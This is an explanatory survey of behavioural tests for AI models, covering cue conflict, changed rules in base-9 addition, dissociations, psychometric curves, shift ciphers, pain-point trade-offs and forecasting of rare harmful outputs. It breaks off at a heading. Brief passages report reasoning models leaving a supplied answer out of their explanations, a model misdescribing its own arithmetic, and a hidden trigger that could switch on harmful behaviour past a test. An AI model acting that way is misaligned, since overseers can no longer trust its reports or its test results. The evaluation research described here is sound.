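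Shape bias is the share of answers that match an image's shape, among those that match either its shape or its texture. If a network labels 20 images by shape, 60 by texture and 20 as something else, its shape bias is 20/80, or 25%. Human observers had a shape bias of about 96%, and ResNet-50, a standard image classifier of the time, had one of about 22%. A network of the same design trained on images with randomly replaced textures had a shape bias of 81%. The architecture therefore did not make a preference for texture inevitable, and the original training images contributed to it.

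Some newer vision models have a shape bias much closer to people's. Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, reported a shape bias of 87% for their largest model. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Are Vision Language Models Texture or Shape Biased and Can We Steer Them?*, studied models that answer questions about images in words, and moved shape bias between 49% and 72% by changing only the prompt. Such a model can evidently use both shape and texture, and its shape bias under one prompt is not a fixed property.

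A cue-conflict test shows which cue a model follows when two cues disagree, but not how well it would do with only one of them. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs Are Not Biased Towards Texture*, Burgert and colleagues (2025) suppressed shape, texture and colour cues separately instead of setting them against each other. They found that ordinary networks relied mostly on local shape (the form of small parts of an object). They dispute the conclusion that Geirhos and colleagues drew from the forced choice between cues.

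Testers can give a language model a prompt that contradicts what it learned in training. For example, if all pigs can fly and Rosa is a pig, then Rosa can fly. A model that checks the logic will accept this argument, while one that checks whether the conclusion is plausible will reject it. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) compares logic problems that agree with world knowledge and ones that conflict with it. On one set of problems, four large models scored between 95% and 100% when the problems agreed with world knowledge and between 49% and 73% when they conflicted. On another set, each model's two scores differed by at most about six points, and two models did slightly better on the conflicting problems. The influence of world knowledge therefore varies with the kind of problem, so testing on only one of these sets would be misleading.

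*The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) changes the entries in a database so that they conflict with facts the model may remember, and keeps the questions the same. GPT-5.4-Mini did equally well on the original and altered tables when it only had to look up an entry. The gap between the two was much larger for questions that required combining tables or longer reasoning, and it was smaller for stronger models but did not disappear. A small gap is informative only if the model does well on the original table, since a model that fails on both versions also has no gap.

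### Changed rules

A changed-rule test keeps the general procedure for a task but alters one of its rules. Column addition, for example, works the same way in base 9 as in base 10, except that a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten. To add 27 and 35 in base 9, one adds 7 and 5 to get twelve, which is one nine and three, then writes 3 and carries 1. The answer is 63, where base 10 would give 62. A model with a general carrying procedure should do about as well in base 9 as in base 10, while a model that depends on practice with base-10 sums should do much worse in base 9.

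In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the same 1,000-question test of two-digit addition in five bases. They also asked it for the number that follows a given number in each base, to check that it understood the notation.

| GPT-4's accuracy | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition, answering directly | 82.3% | 23.4% | 100.0% | 38.4% | 63.0% |
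| Addition, told to think step by step | 60.2% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
| Naming the next number | 98.0% | 90.0% | 100.0% | 91.0% | 100.0% |

GPT-4 could count in base 9 nine times out of ten, so misunderstanding the notation cannot explain most of its errors in addition. The model did better in bases 8 and 16, which are more common in writing about computers, than in bases 9 and 11, which are the closest to base 10. Its performance therefore followed the familiarity of the base rather than its closeness to base 10.

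Other tasks gave similar results. When told to think step by step, GPT-4 was 88% accurate at judging whether four-move chess openings were legal. When Wu and colleagues swapped the starting squares of the knights and bishops, its accuracy fell to 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4 named the new starting squares correctly every time.

People would probably also make more mistakes in base 9 at first, but Wu and colleagues hypothesise that they can apply a new rule given enough time to reason and revise their work. Sixteen worked examples also raised GPT-4's base-9 accuracy from 39% to 88%. So few examples cannot have contained the answers to 1,000 other sums, so the model must have used a procedure that works beyond the examples. Its default performance without them therefore understated what it could do. The researchers conclude that reasoning and recitation coexist in these models,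 and that the question in their title need not have a single answer.

A model that uses a general procedure can also score badly because the procedure has extra steps. Wu and colleagues raise this possibility for a task in which the model must name a note of a famous tune in an unusual key. Musicians often recall the tune in its usual key and then transpose it, and they can make mistakes in the added step. A model might similarly convert base-9 numbers to base 10, add them and convert the result back. Its wrong answers would help to show whether it did this or ignored the new rule. An answer of 62 to the base-9 sum 27 + 35 suggests that the model ignored the rule, whereas a model that converts would make errors of various sizes, including on sums with no carry.

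Later tests with changed rules showed similar drops in performance. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two small models trained by reinforcement learning. Under rules that contradicted ordinary knowledge, their accuracy fell from 75% to 41% and from 64% to 36%. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) changed what the instructions in a small programming language do and asked models to reason about programs written in it. A range of models, including open and leading commercial ones, performed much worse, even though the prompt contained the new rules.

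Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, still have trouble with unusual bases. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight reasoning models base-7 and base-10 problems with numbers of up to ten digits, and allowed 32 attempts at each problem. Every model solved every base-10 addition problem at least once, but an average of 40% of base-7 multiplication problems remained unsolved. These results differ in operation as well as base, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of base.

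Three-digit addition gives a fairer comparison. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, solved only 8% of the base-7 problems on its first attempt but 98% within 32 attempts, compared with 100% in base 10. Such a sum has several hundred possible answers, so random guessing would rarely succeed in 32 tries. The model could apparently carry out some procedure for base 7, but did so unreliably. The same model never solved a base-7 multiplication problem with seven or more digits. A tester who recorded only first attempts would see low scores in both cases and miss the difference.

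### Single and double dissociations

A dissociation is a result in which a manipulation changes performance on one task and not on another. Neuropsychologists have long used dissociations to argue from the selective losses of patients with brain damage to separate abilities. Suppose a language model has to choose the right operation for a word problem, or to calculate a sum that is already set out. It normally scores 95% on both tasks. Here are some invented scores under two manipulations:

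| Manipulation | Choosing the operation | Calculating the sum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Numbers written in base 9 | 94% | 60% |
| Words in scrambled order | 60% | 94% |

The base-9 results alone are a single dissociation, meaning that the unfamiliar notation impaired calculation but not the choice of operation. Calculation might use a part of the model that choosing an operation does not, or it may simply be harder. Suppose both tasks draw on one shared capacity, and choosing needs 20 units while calculating needs 70. If the notation cuts the available capacity from 100 units to 60, calculation suffers and choosing does not, even though the model has no separate parts for the two tasks. Varying the difficulty of both tasks in steps helps to check whether difficulty explains the results.

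The two rows together form a double dissociation, which one shared capacity cannot explain. If scrambling the words disrupted the choice of operation by reducing that capacity, it would have to reduce it below 20 units, and calculation would then fail too.

Even a double dissociation does not prove that the model has a separate module for each task. Suppose a model has two components, *a* and *b*, each with a strength of 1. It succeeds at choosing if 2*a* + *b* is at least 2, and at calculating if *a* + 2*b* is at least 2. Normally both totals are 3. If base 9 disables *b*, the totals are 2 for choosing and 1 for calculating, so only calculating fails. If scrambling disables *a*, the totals are 1 and 2, so only choosing fails. The result is a double dissociation even though both tasks use both components.

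A further difficulty is that black-box testers can change only the input. Scrambling the words removes information that only one of the tasks needs, so it could produce the scores in its row of the table without impairing any part of the model. State-trace analysis plots the scores on two tasks against each other across many conditions, and it tests more directly whether one capacity is enough to explain both sets of scores.

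*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) reports a contrast that resembles a single dissociation, although it compares two tasks without a manipulation. An interventional question asks what a program would do if someone changed one of its values. A counterfactual question asks what would have happened in a particular past run, which may require working out a hidden value first. For example, if a program adds a hidden number to its input and turned 3 into 10, the hidden number was 7, so an input of 5 would have given 12. The reasoning models o4-mini and QwQ-32B answered nearly all the interventional questions about code correctly, but fewer than half of the counterfactual ones. This locates a weakness in the extra work that counterfactual questions require, but it does not show that the models have a separate part for that work, because a counterfactual question includes an interventional one and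 is therefore harder by construction.

### Asking the model

A tester can also ask a model how it does a task. The answer might draw on information about the model itself, or it might repeat what people usually write about such tasks. Self-report is useful only if the tester can tell which.

Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) found in *Tell Me About Yourself* that models can describe some dispositions they acquired in training. Models trained to choose risky gambles over safe ones described themselves as risk-seeking, and models trained to write insecure code reported that their code was insecure. None of the training examples included a description of the behaviour. Common text about AI models cannot easily explain these answers, because the researchers had only just introduced the behaviours and the models' descriptions changed with them. The risky-gamble result could instead arise because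 a model trained to pick bold options also picks bold words about itself. This explanation fits the insecure-code result less well, because the training examples were programs and the report was an ordinary sentence.

A model's report of how it reached an answer can be wrong even when the answer is right. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) examined how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model adds 36 and 59. Using white-box access, they found that one pathway estimated the sum while another worked out that its last digit was 5, and the model combined the two to get 95. When they asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one. They suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations but had to develop its own way of doing the sums.

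The two findings are compatible. A disposition such as risk-seeking affects many of a model's outputs, so training may change the model's self-descriptions along with its choices. But ordinary training text does not indicate which procedure the model uses for addition. Claude's report of how it adds is therefore poor evidence about its procedure, though it shows that the model knows the school method.

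Testers can sometimes check a model's explanation of its answer using behaviour alone. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?*, gave ten reasoning models the altered problems from *Recitation over Reasoning*. The models averaged 28% when they saw only the problem and 85% when the prompt also contained the correct answer. The supplied answer clearly affected most of the successes, but on average the models mentioned it in only about 20% of their responses. Explanations that left it out were incomplete but not necessarily false, since nobody had asked the models to list what influenced them. The result only weakly supports the researchers' further inference that the models' memories are tied more to answers than to methods of reasoning, because any system that can copy an answer from its prompt would do better with the answer supplied.

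### Unrequested changes

Most tests record how a model performs the task it was given. A tester can instead look at what else the model changes. If someone asks an image-editing model to replace the name on a shop sign, the rest of the picture should stay the same. *Edit Spillover as a Probe* (Li and Chu, 2026) describes a model that was asked to change "Old Wang Noodle House" to "Xinhua Bookstore" and did so. It also changed "Old Wang Special Noodles" on a distant menu to "Xinhua Special Noodles", though the instruction did not mention the menu. This suggests that the model had connected the two names.

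Li and Chu gave five image-editing models 200 images with a box around the text to be replaced. Between 3.5% and 11.5% of the pixels outside the box changed, depending on the model. An edit might spread because the model fails to confine it to the box, or because the model associates the edited text with something elsewhere in the picture. Poor confinement should mostly affect nearby areas, whatever they contain, while association should affect related areas even when they are far away. Li and Chu sorted the changed regions by their distance from the box and by their similarity to the edited text, as measured by an image-comparison model called CLIP. Across the five models, between 27% and 41% of the changed regions were both distant and similar, and the researchers took these as signs of knowledge about the world.

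The similarity measure is too crude for that conclusion. CLIP gives any two pieces of text in these images a high similarity score, about 0.78 on average. Li and Chu set the threshold for "related" at 0.80, roughly the median, so about half of all regions would pass even if the model had changed text at random. Among the distant regions that changed, between 37% and 51% passed. The proportion of related regions stayed roughly constant as distance increased, which Li and Chu argue means knowledge must be involved, but it would also stay constant if the measure detected only the common appearance of text.

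To separate the two explanations, a tester needs to compare how often changes occur in distant text that names the shop and in equally distant text that does not. The benchmark includes groups of images designed for this kind of comparison, but the overall percentages do not show the result. If only the related text changed often, that would be much better evidence of an association than the total amount of spillover.

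## Raising difficulty or pressure step by step

Most of the tests above compare two versions of an input. A tester can also change an input gradually and record the model's behaviour at each level. Two mechanisms that would produce the same score at one level would often produce differently shaped curves across several levels. The quantity varied may be the difficulty of a task, the stakes of a choice, the number of attempts, the number of steps an agent needs to reach its goal, or the size of a disturbance to an image.

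### The response curve

Psychologists have long measured how the chance that a person detects a faint light or sound depends on its strength. They call this response curve a psychometric function, and a common formula for it is

P(*x*) = *g* + (1 − *g* − *l*) F((*x* − *a*)/*b*)

Here P(*x*) is the chance of a correct answer at strength *x*, and F is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. One choice is the logistic function, F(*u*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), which equals 0.5 when *u* is 0. The other four letters are properties of the person or model under test, and of the task:

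- *g*, the guessing rate, is the accuracy that remains when the signal is too weak to help.
- *l*, the lapse rate, is the share of errors that remain however strong the signal is.
- *a*, the threshold, is the strength at which accuracy is halfway between *g* and 1 − *l*.
- *b*, the spread, is larger when the curve climbs more gradually.

Suppose a model has to identify road signs in photographs by choosing from four options, and *x* is the contrast of the photograph in per cent. Let *g* be 0.25, *l* 0.04, *a* 20 and *b* 5. At a contrast of 20%, F(0) is 0.5, so the accuracy is 0.25 + 0.71 × 0.5, or 60.5%. At 30%, F(2) is 0.881 and the accuracy is 87.5%. Accuracy never rises above 96%. If larger values of *x* make a task harder, *a* − *x* replaces *x* − *a* and the curve falls as *x* increases.

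A single score cannot determine all four unknowns. A model that scores 60.5% at a contrast of 20% might have the curve above, or it might be able to identify only some of the signs and score 60.5% at any contrast. A second test at a contrast of 60% would distinguish these cases, because a model with that curve would score 96%.

With two options, guessing alone gives 50% accuracy, so the threshold must be set higher. *Galvanic vestibular stimulation produces cross-modal improvements in visual thresholds* (2021), for example, uses curves that run from 50% to 100% and puts the threshold at 75%. If a tester assumes that the lapse rate *l* is zero, a few slips on the easiest items will flatten the fitted curve, and the tester may mistake them for a gradual loss of ability.

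The shape of a curve can suggest a mechanism, but other explanations usually fit the same shape:

| Shape | Mechanism that could produce it | Rival explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradual slope | Many small steps, each of which can fail | A mixture of items, each with its own sharp threshold |
| Plateau above guessing | Recall of some of the answers | Clues in the answer options, or a scale that has stopped making the task harder |
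| Sudden step | A change of strategy, or a fixed limit on memory | All-or-nothing scoring, or levels too far apart |
| Peak or reversal | A familiar case, or a second procedure that takes over | Levels that the model does not rank in the order the tester intended |

To choose between these explanations, a tester usually has to vary something else as well or examine the errors.

### Distance, familiarity and likelihood in a shift cipher

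A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 3, "CAT" becomes "FDW", and the reader decodes it by counting back three places. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) used this task in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* to study what language models do when a prompt tells them to write out their working. The task suits this purpose because a shift can be long and still familiar. A shift of 13 takes the most counting, but it is by far the most common shift in web text, since some online forums use it to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions.

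The researchers prepared seven-letter strings in five groups, from real words such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw". They grouped the strings by the probability that an older language model, GPT-2, gave them. GPT-4 then decoded 100 strings from each group at every shift from 1 to 25. The researchers compared its results with four possible ways of working:

- Exact rule-following would give 100% accuracy at every shift.
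- Noisy stepwise reasoning, in which each step can fail, would do worse as the number of steps grew.
- Memorisation would do best at a shift of 13.
- A pull towards probable text would favour real words over nonsense at any shift.

Suppose GPT-4 reasons noisily, with a 1% chance of miscounting each place it moves through the alphabet, and always counts in the shorter direction. A seven-letter word with a shift of 4 takes 28 counts, so GPT-4 would get it right 75% of the time (0.99²⁸). Its accuracy would be 43% at a shift of 12 and 40% at 13, but 93% at 25, because counting forward one place gives the same letter as counting back 25.

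GPT-4's accuracy did fall as the shift rose from 1 to 12, and it recovered towards 25. But it peaked at 13, where accuracy would be lowest if the model relied on noisy reasoning alone. GPT-4 also did better when the answer was a more probable word. At a shift of 13, it decoded 70% of the most probable words and 26% of the least probable, and at a shift of 4, 53% and 8%. Each of these influences had a clear effect in a statistical model that included them all. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B showed similar trends. Prabhakar and her co-authors conclude that the models combine noisy reasoning with memorisation and a bias towards probable text.

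GPT-4's errors support the idea that it counts in both directions. At shifts from 20 to 23, it often moved the right distance in the wrong direction. With a shift of 22, for example, it should have counted forward four places but sometimes counted back four.

This habit suggests a rival explanation for the peak. Thirteen is half of 26, so counting 13 places forward or back gives the same letter, and a model that confuses the two directions loses nothing. The researchers' comparison of GPT-4's written working with its final answers helps to test this explanation. Each row here covers 100 strings:

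| Strings | Shift | Every letter right in the working | Final answer right | Final answer right after wrong working |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most probable | 4 | 26 | 53 | 34 |
| Most probable | 13 | 16 | 70 | 55 |
| Least probable | 4 | 21 | 8 | 1 |
| Least probable | 13 | 16 | 26 | 19 |

GPT-4's final answers were better at a shift of 13 than at 4, but its working was no better and may have been worse. Confusing the direction of the shift less often would have improved the working too, so it cannot easily explain the better answers. A memorised route straight from the coded word to the answer can explain them, as Prabhakar and colleagues suggest. However, the counts don't show how many letters were wrong, and the faulty working may have been closer to the right word at 13 than at 4.

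The table also shows the pull towards probable text. If the working gives S, T, A, Z, a model drawn to probable words may answer "stay". This corrects the answer if the model made a slip in its working, but introduces an error if the right answer is "staz". At a shift of 4, GPT-4 recovered from wrong working on 34 of the most probable words but only one of the least probable. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) had already described more extreme cases, in which GPT-4 "decoded" a message into a well-known saying.

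Two further tests narrowed down where the noise came from. When the researchers replaced the letters with numbers, GPT-4 was almost perfect, so it could do the necessary arithmetic. When they told it to work through the letters but write an asterisk in place of each one, it did about as badly as with no working, with zero accuracy at most shifts. GPT-4 evidently needed to write out the letters to produce the answer.

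In *When a Language Model Is Optimized for Reasoning, Does It Still Show Embers of Autoregression?*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated part of the test on o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. Its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. On less probable answers, it did better at the more familiar shift of 13 than at 12. On the most probable answers, it did about as well at both, but its scores there were close to the maximum, which left little room for a difference.

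OpenAI hid o1-preview's working but reported its length in tokens. The model used far more tokens at a shift of 12 than at 13, even where its accuracy was nearly the same. Token counts can therefore reveal a difference in difficulty that is not visible in accuracy.

Uncommon shifts also caused trouble for some later models. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) found that an improved prompt helped more at uncommon shifts than at common ones, and that weaker reasoning models, such as o3-mini at its low setting, also improved. If a model decodes every short word perfectly, its accuracy is the same at every shift and can't show which procedure it uses. A tester would then have to use longer or stranger messages, or measure the length of the model's working.

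### Scales of task demand

Unlike letter shifts, most exam questions have no built-in numerical scale. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 scales for rating what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science or understanding of other people's beliefs. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. They had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on these scales. On a sample of the questions, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the ratings five people agreed on.

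The researchers then plotted a model's accuracy against one demand at a time and fitted a logistic curve. They defined the model's ability as the level of demand at which it has a 50% chance of success. For Llama 3.1 405B, this was 4.3 on the natural science scale. The model's chance of success rises as the demand falls, but it still gets some questions below 4.3 wrong.

Unlike an average score, this measure does not depend much on the mixture of questions. Llama correctly answered 62% of the questions used for its natural-science curve. Zhou and colleagues point out that repeating all the level-5 questions 500 times would lower its average to below 40%. The accuracy at level 5 and the curve would stay the same.

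The researchers also rate three other properties of a question that can distort the result: its volume, how unusual it is and how hard it is to guess. Volume is based on how long a competent person would need. It matters because a question that bundles ten easy sums, and counts as correct only if all ten are right, is hard without demanding much mathematics. Unusualness matters because a model may have memorised a common question. Guessing affects the ability figure because the researchers' logistic curve runs from 0 to 1. If every question had four options, a model with 50% accuracy would be only a third of the way from guessing to perfection, so the 50% point would overstate its ability.

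A falling curve may partly reflect demands other than the one it is named for. To isolate knowledge of natural science, Zhou and colleagues removed every question that had a higher rating on some other demand, which left 3,785 questions. At level 2, the other demands can then be no higher than 2, but at level 5 they can be as high as 5. The demand for logical reasoning, for example, may therefore rise along the same curve and cause some of the decline.

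Comparisons between models give some evidence that the scales measure different things. Across three model families, scores on the knowledge scales depended mostly on model size. Training a model to write long chains of reasoning raised its scores for logic, mathematics, abstraction and, more surprisingly, understanding other minds. This resembles a dissociation, although the models differ in more than one way. *Scales++* (2025) later used the same kind of ratings to choose small sets of questions that can stand in for full benchmarks.

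### Trading points against pain

Testers can also raise the stakes of a choice and look for the level at which a model chooses differently. Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, adapted a method from research on animals. They asked language models to choose 1, 2 or 3, gave them that many points, and told them to maximise their points. In other versions, they added that choosing 3 would bring a momentary feeling of pain, rated from 1 to 10. They ran each version 50 times. Without the threat of pain, all nine models chose 3 every time.

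| Share of runs in which the model chose 3 | Pain 2 | Pain 3 | Pain 4 | Pain 6 | Pain 8 | Pain 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 30% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 40% | 22% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Command R+ | 98% | 98% | 100% | 24% | 10% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 88% | 68% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

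The switch point is the pain level at which the fitted chance of choosing 3 falls to 50%. It plays the same role as the threshold *a*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's switch point was between pain levels 2 and 3, and Command R+'s was between 5 and 6. Llama chose 3 less often as the pain increased, but it did not choose the safer options in a majority of runs at any pain level.

Gemini's response could be flat because the model is insensitive to the degree of pain, or because its switch point lies below the lowest level in the game. Keeling and his co-authors suggest that safety training may have taught it to avoid any threat of pain, which would hide a graded response. A tester could look for a graded response by offering 3,000 points instead of three.

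A model might produce a curve like Claude's just by reacting to the size of the number in the prompt. Two results count against the simplest version of this objection. In one, the researchers replaced the numbers with words from "extremely mild" to "excruciating", and Claude still switched, between "mild" and "moderate". In the other, they attached a pleasure rated from 1 to 10 to option 2, and Claude chose option 3 every time, whatever the rating, so the same numbers had different effects depending on what they measured.

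Keeling and colleagues raise a broader version of the objection, which still applies. The models were trained on a great deal of text about how people respond to pain, so a model may represent how strongly pain motivates people, and imitate their choices, without any motivation of its own. The researchers consider the results evidence of such a representation, but say the results do not show that the models feel anything.

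The wording of a scale can produce a false reversal, as happened with Command R+. The model avoided option 3 when the penalty was "extremely intense" pain but chose it again when the penalty was "excruciating" pain. The researchers think it did not rank the words in the intended order. It's unlikely that the worst pain deterred it less.

The game varied the pain but kept the points fixed, whereas the hermit crab experiments that Keeling and his co-authors describe varied both the shock and the quality of the shell. Crabs abandoned poor shells at an average shock of 15 volts and good shells at an average of 17.7 volts. A switch point that moves with the reward is better evidence that an animal or a model weighs pain against reward, rather than applying a fixed rule such as "avoid any pain above 3".

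### From a few samples to rare behaviours

A model that refuses a dangerous request 100 times may comply on the next attempt. The number of attempts is therefore another measure of intensity, and it can reach billions once a company releases the model. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used tests on 100 to 1,000 requests to try to predict what would happen over tens of thousands.

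Their method starts by measuring how likely each request is to produce the unwanted behaviour, including requests that have never produced it. In most experiments, they calculated the probability of one particular harmful answer from the model's token probabilities. Two requests that both end in refusal can have very different risks, such as one in a thousand and one in a billion.

The researchers then look at how the highest risk grows with the number of requests. Suppose that one request in 100 has a risk of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has a risk of at least 10⁻⁴. The tenfold increase in requests has halved the exponent. If the pattern continues, one request in 10,000 will have a risk of at least 10⁻², and one in 100,000 a risk of at least 10⁻¹. They assume that the negative logarithm of the risk shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in requests. The relation is then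 a straight line on suitable axes, and they fit this line to the ten riskiest requests in the test. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics for the largest values in a sample.

Researchers used a new method to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances. Its forecasts were wrong by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a log-normal distribution to all the test results, was wrong by an average of 2.4 orders, a factor of about 250. The simpler method also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

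The new forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If the average error covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

The researchers also tested the method on full responses sampled repeatedly from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Here the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether some request would succeed more than half the time.

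A behaviour can become likely across many requests even if each request carries little risk. If each of 10,000 requests has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude when they started from 1,000 requests.

These forecasts assume that later requests resemble the ones in the test. An attacker who adapts to the model's refusals breaks this assumption. A hidden condition that switches on harmful behaviour could also break it, since the ten riskiest requests in the test may give no sign of that condition. The experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase in requests, far less than the increase from a small test to billions of uses.

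### Letting each answer set the next level

Most tests far from the threshold add little information about it, so testing every level many times is inefficient. A staircase procedure instead uses each answer to choose the next level. To find out how many digits a model can add, a tester might start with ten-digit numbers, then add a digit after each correct answer and remove one after each wrong answer. The level soon moves back and forth around the length at which the model is right half the time. The Hungarian scientist Georg von Békésy first used this kind of method in 1947, according to a source that *Psychophysical Evaluation of Human Performance in Detecting Digital Face Image Manipulations* (2022) cites.

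This simple rule fails when there are only two possible answers. Guessing is then right half the time, so the staircase settles around levels where the person or model is only guessing, as *Effects of motion cueing on longitudinal acceleration perception in a driving simulator* (2026) points out. One remedy is to make the task harder only after three correct answers in a row, and easier after any error. The staircase then settles where the chance of getting three in a row right is one half. If *p* is the chance of a correct answer, *p*³ = 0.5, so *p* is about 79.4%.

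Another remedy is to use different step sizes after correct answers and errors. If *p* is the probability of a correct answer, the difficulty level is stable when *p* times the step towards harder tasks equals (1 − *p*) times the step towards easier ones, because the average movement is then zero. For the test to settle at 75% correct, the step after an error must be three times as large as the step after a correct answer.

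The tester estimates the threshold from the reversals, the points at which the staircase changes direction. *Perceptual learning in contour detection transfer across changes in contour path* (2024) describes an experiment on human vision in which staircases ended after 15 reversals or 100 trials. The researchers discarded the first seven reversals, when the level was still settling, and averaged the levels at the other eight.

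A staircase is most useful when only a few trials are practical, for example because an AI agent needs hours to complete each task. But it concentrates the trials near one point, so it measures the rest of the curve less well. *Estimating psychometric functions from adaptive designs* (2022) shows that choosing levels this way also biases the estimated slope when there are few trials.

The procedure also assumes that accuracy only falls as the level rises. In the shift cipher, a staircase that started at a shift of 1 could settle around 5 or 6 and never reach the peak at 13 or the recovery towards 25. A tester should try a few levels across the whole range before starting a staircase on an unfamiliar scale.

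## Recovering an agent's world model from its choices

The point at which an agent changes its choice can show what it has learned about its surroundings. Suppose a gambler can bet on how many times a bent coin will land heads in ten tosses. If she prefers "more than 2" to "at most 2", but prefers "at most 3" to "more than 3", she is acting as if the coin lands heads about 30% of the time, even if she has never put a number on it.

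*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a tester can recover a world model from an AI agent's choices if the agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals. The recovered model consists of approximate probabilities for what follows each of the agent's actions. The tester needs only black-box access, but must be able to set the agent's goals.

### Environments, goals and failure rates

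The theorem is about environments with a finite number of states. In each state the agent takes one of at least two actions, and the state and the action together determine the probability of each possible next state. For example, when a warehouse robot pushes a stiff door, the door opens 30% of the time. Anyone with the full list of such probabilities could simulate the environment, so Richens and colleagues designed their procedure to recover that list. For the proof, they assume that the probabilities never change, that the agent can get from any state to any other, that it can see which state it is in, and that it doesn't choose at random.

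The simplest goals are to reach a state or take an action, either now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can form a sequence, and the number of goals in the sequence is its depth. A robot that has to go to the kitchen and then switch on the dishwasher has a goal of depth 2. A goal may also offer alternatives, and the agent succeeds by completing any one of them.

No real agent is perfect, so the theorem allows a failure rate, *d*. The agent's chance of success on every goal up to a given depth must be at least (1 − *d*) times the best chance any agent could have. If the best possible chance is 50% and *d* is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 45% of the time. This condition restricts only the agent's performance, not how it works.

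### The choice that reveals a probability

To measure the probability *p* that a push opens the door, the tester gives the robot a goal with two alternatives:

- turn left, then push the door ten times and have it open at most *k* times
- turn right, then push the door ten times and have it open more than *k* times

The robot goes back to the closed door between pushes. Its first turn commits it to one alternative, and after that it cannot affect how often the door opens. All it can do is pick the likelier outcome at the start. If *p* is 0.3, the chances are:

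| *k* | Door opens at most *k* times | Door opens more than *k* times | Best first turn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 14.9% | 85.1% | Right |
| 2 | 38.3% | 61.7% | Right |
| 3 | 65.0% | 35.0% | Left |
| 4 | 85.0% | 15.0% | Left |

An optimal robot therefore switches from right to left at *k* = 3. It switches there only if *p* is between about 0.26 and 0.36, so a tester who doesn't know *p* can infer this range from the switch. With 100 pushes, a switch at *k* = 30 would narrow the range to between about 0.296 and 0.306.

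The tester doesn't have to wait for the pushes, because the first turn reveals the choice. They also don't have to try every *k*, because they can find the switch among 100 pushes with about seven questions by halving the remaining range each time. They then repeat the process for every other combination of state, action and next state.

An imperfect robot may switch too early or too late, but only within limits. With a failure rate of 0.4, its chance of success must be at least 60% of the best available. At *k* = 2, turning right has a 61.7% chance of success, so the robot needs at least 37.0%. Turning left gives it 38.3%, so it can switch there. It can't switch at 1, where turning left gives it only 14.9%, and it can't wait until 4, because turning right at *k* = 3 gives it 35.0% when it needs 39.0%.

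### How accurate the estimate is

The number of openings in *m* pushes has an average of *mp* and a standard deviation of √(*mp*(1 − *p*)). Richens and colleagues use a standard inequality to show that the switch lies within 1/√(1 − *d*) standard deviations of the average. Dividing by *m* turns this into a limit on the error in *p*. Their final bound uses the goal's depth, *n*, instead of the number of pushes:

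error ≤ √( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *d*)) )

Ten pushes make a goal of depth 21, because the first turn counts once and each push counts twice, once for going to the door and pushing and once for the result. For *p* = 0.3 and an optimal agent, the bound is:

| Depth of goal | Largest possible error in *p* |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.216 |
| 100 | 0.065 |
| 1,000 | 0.021 |

These are worst-case figures, and the actual error is often smaller. At depth 21 the bound is 0.145, but the switch at *k* = 3 already narrows *p* to a range 0.1 wide. The researchers also prove that, for nearly optimal agents and deep goals, the error shrinks faster than the bound does.

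Greater depth can make up for poor performance. If an agent has a failure rate of 0.9 on goals of depth 1,000, meaning it achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, the error bound is still 0.065, the same as for an optimal agent at depth 100. The bound is less useful for rare events. For an event with probability 0.001, the bound at depth 1,000 is 0.0014 even for an optimal agent. This is larger than the probability itself, so the bound does not guarantee that the tester can distinguish the event from an impossible one.

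### Why one-step goals reveal nothing

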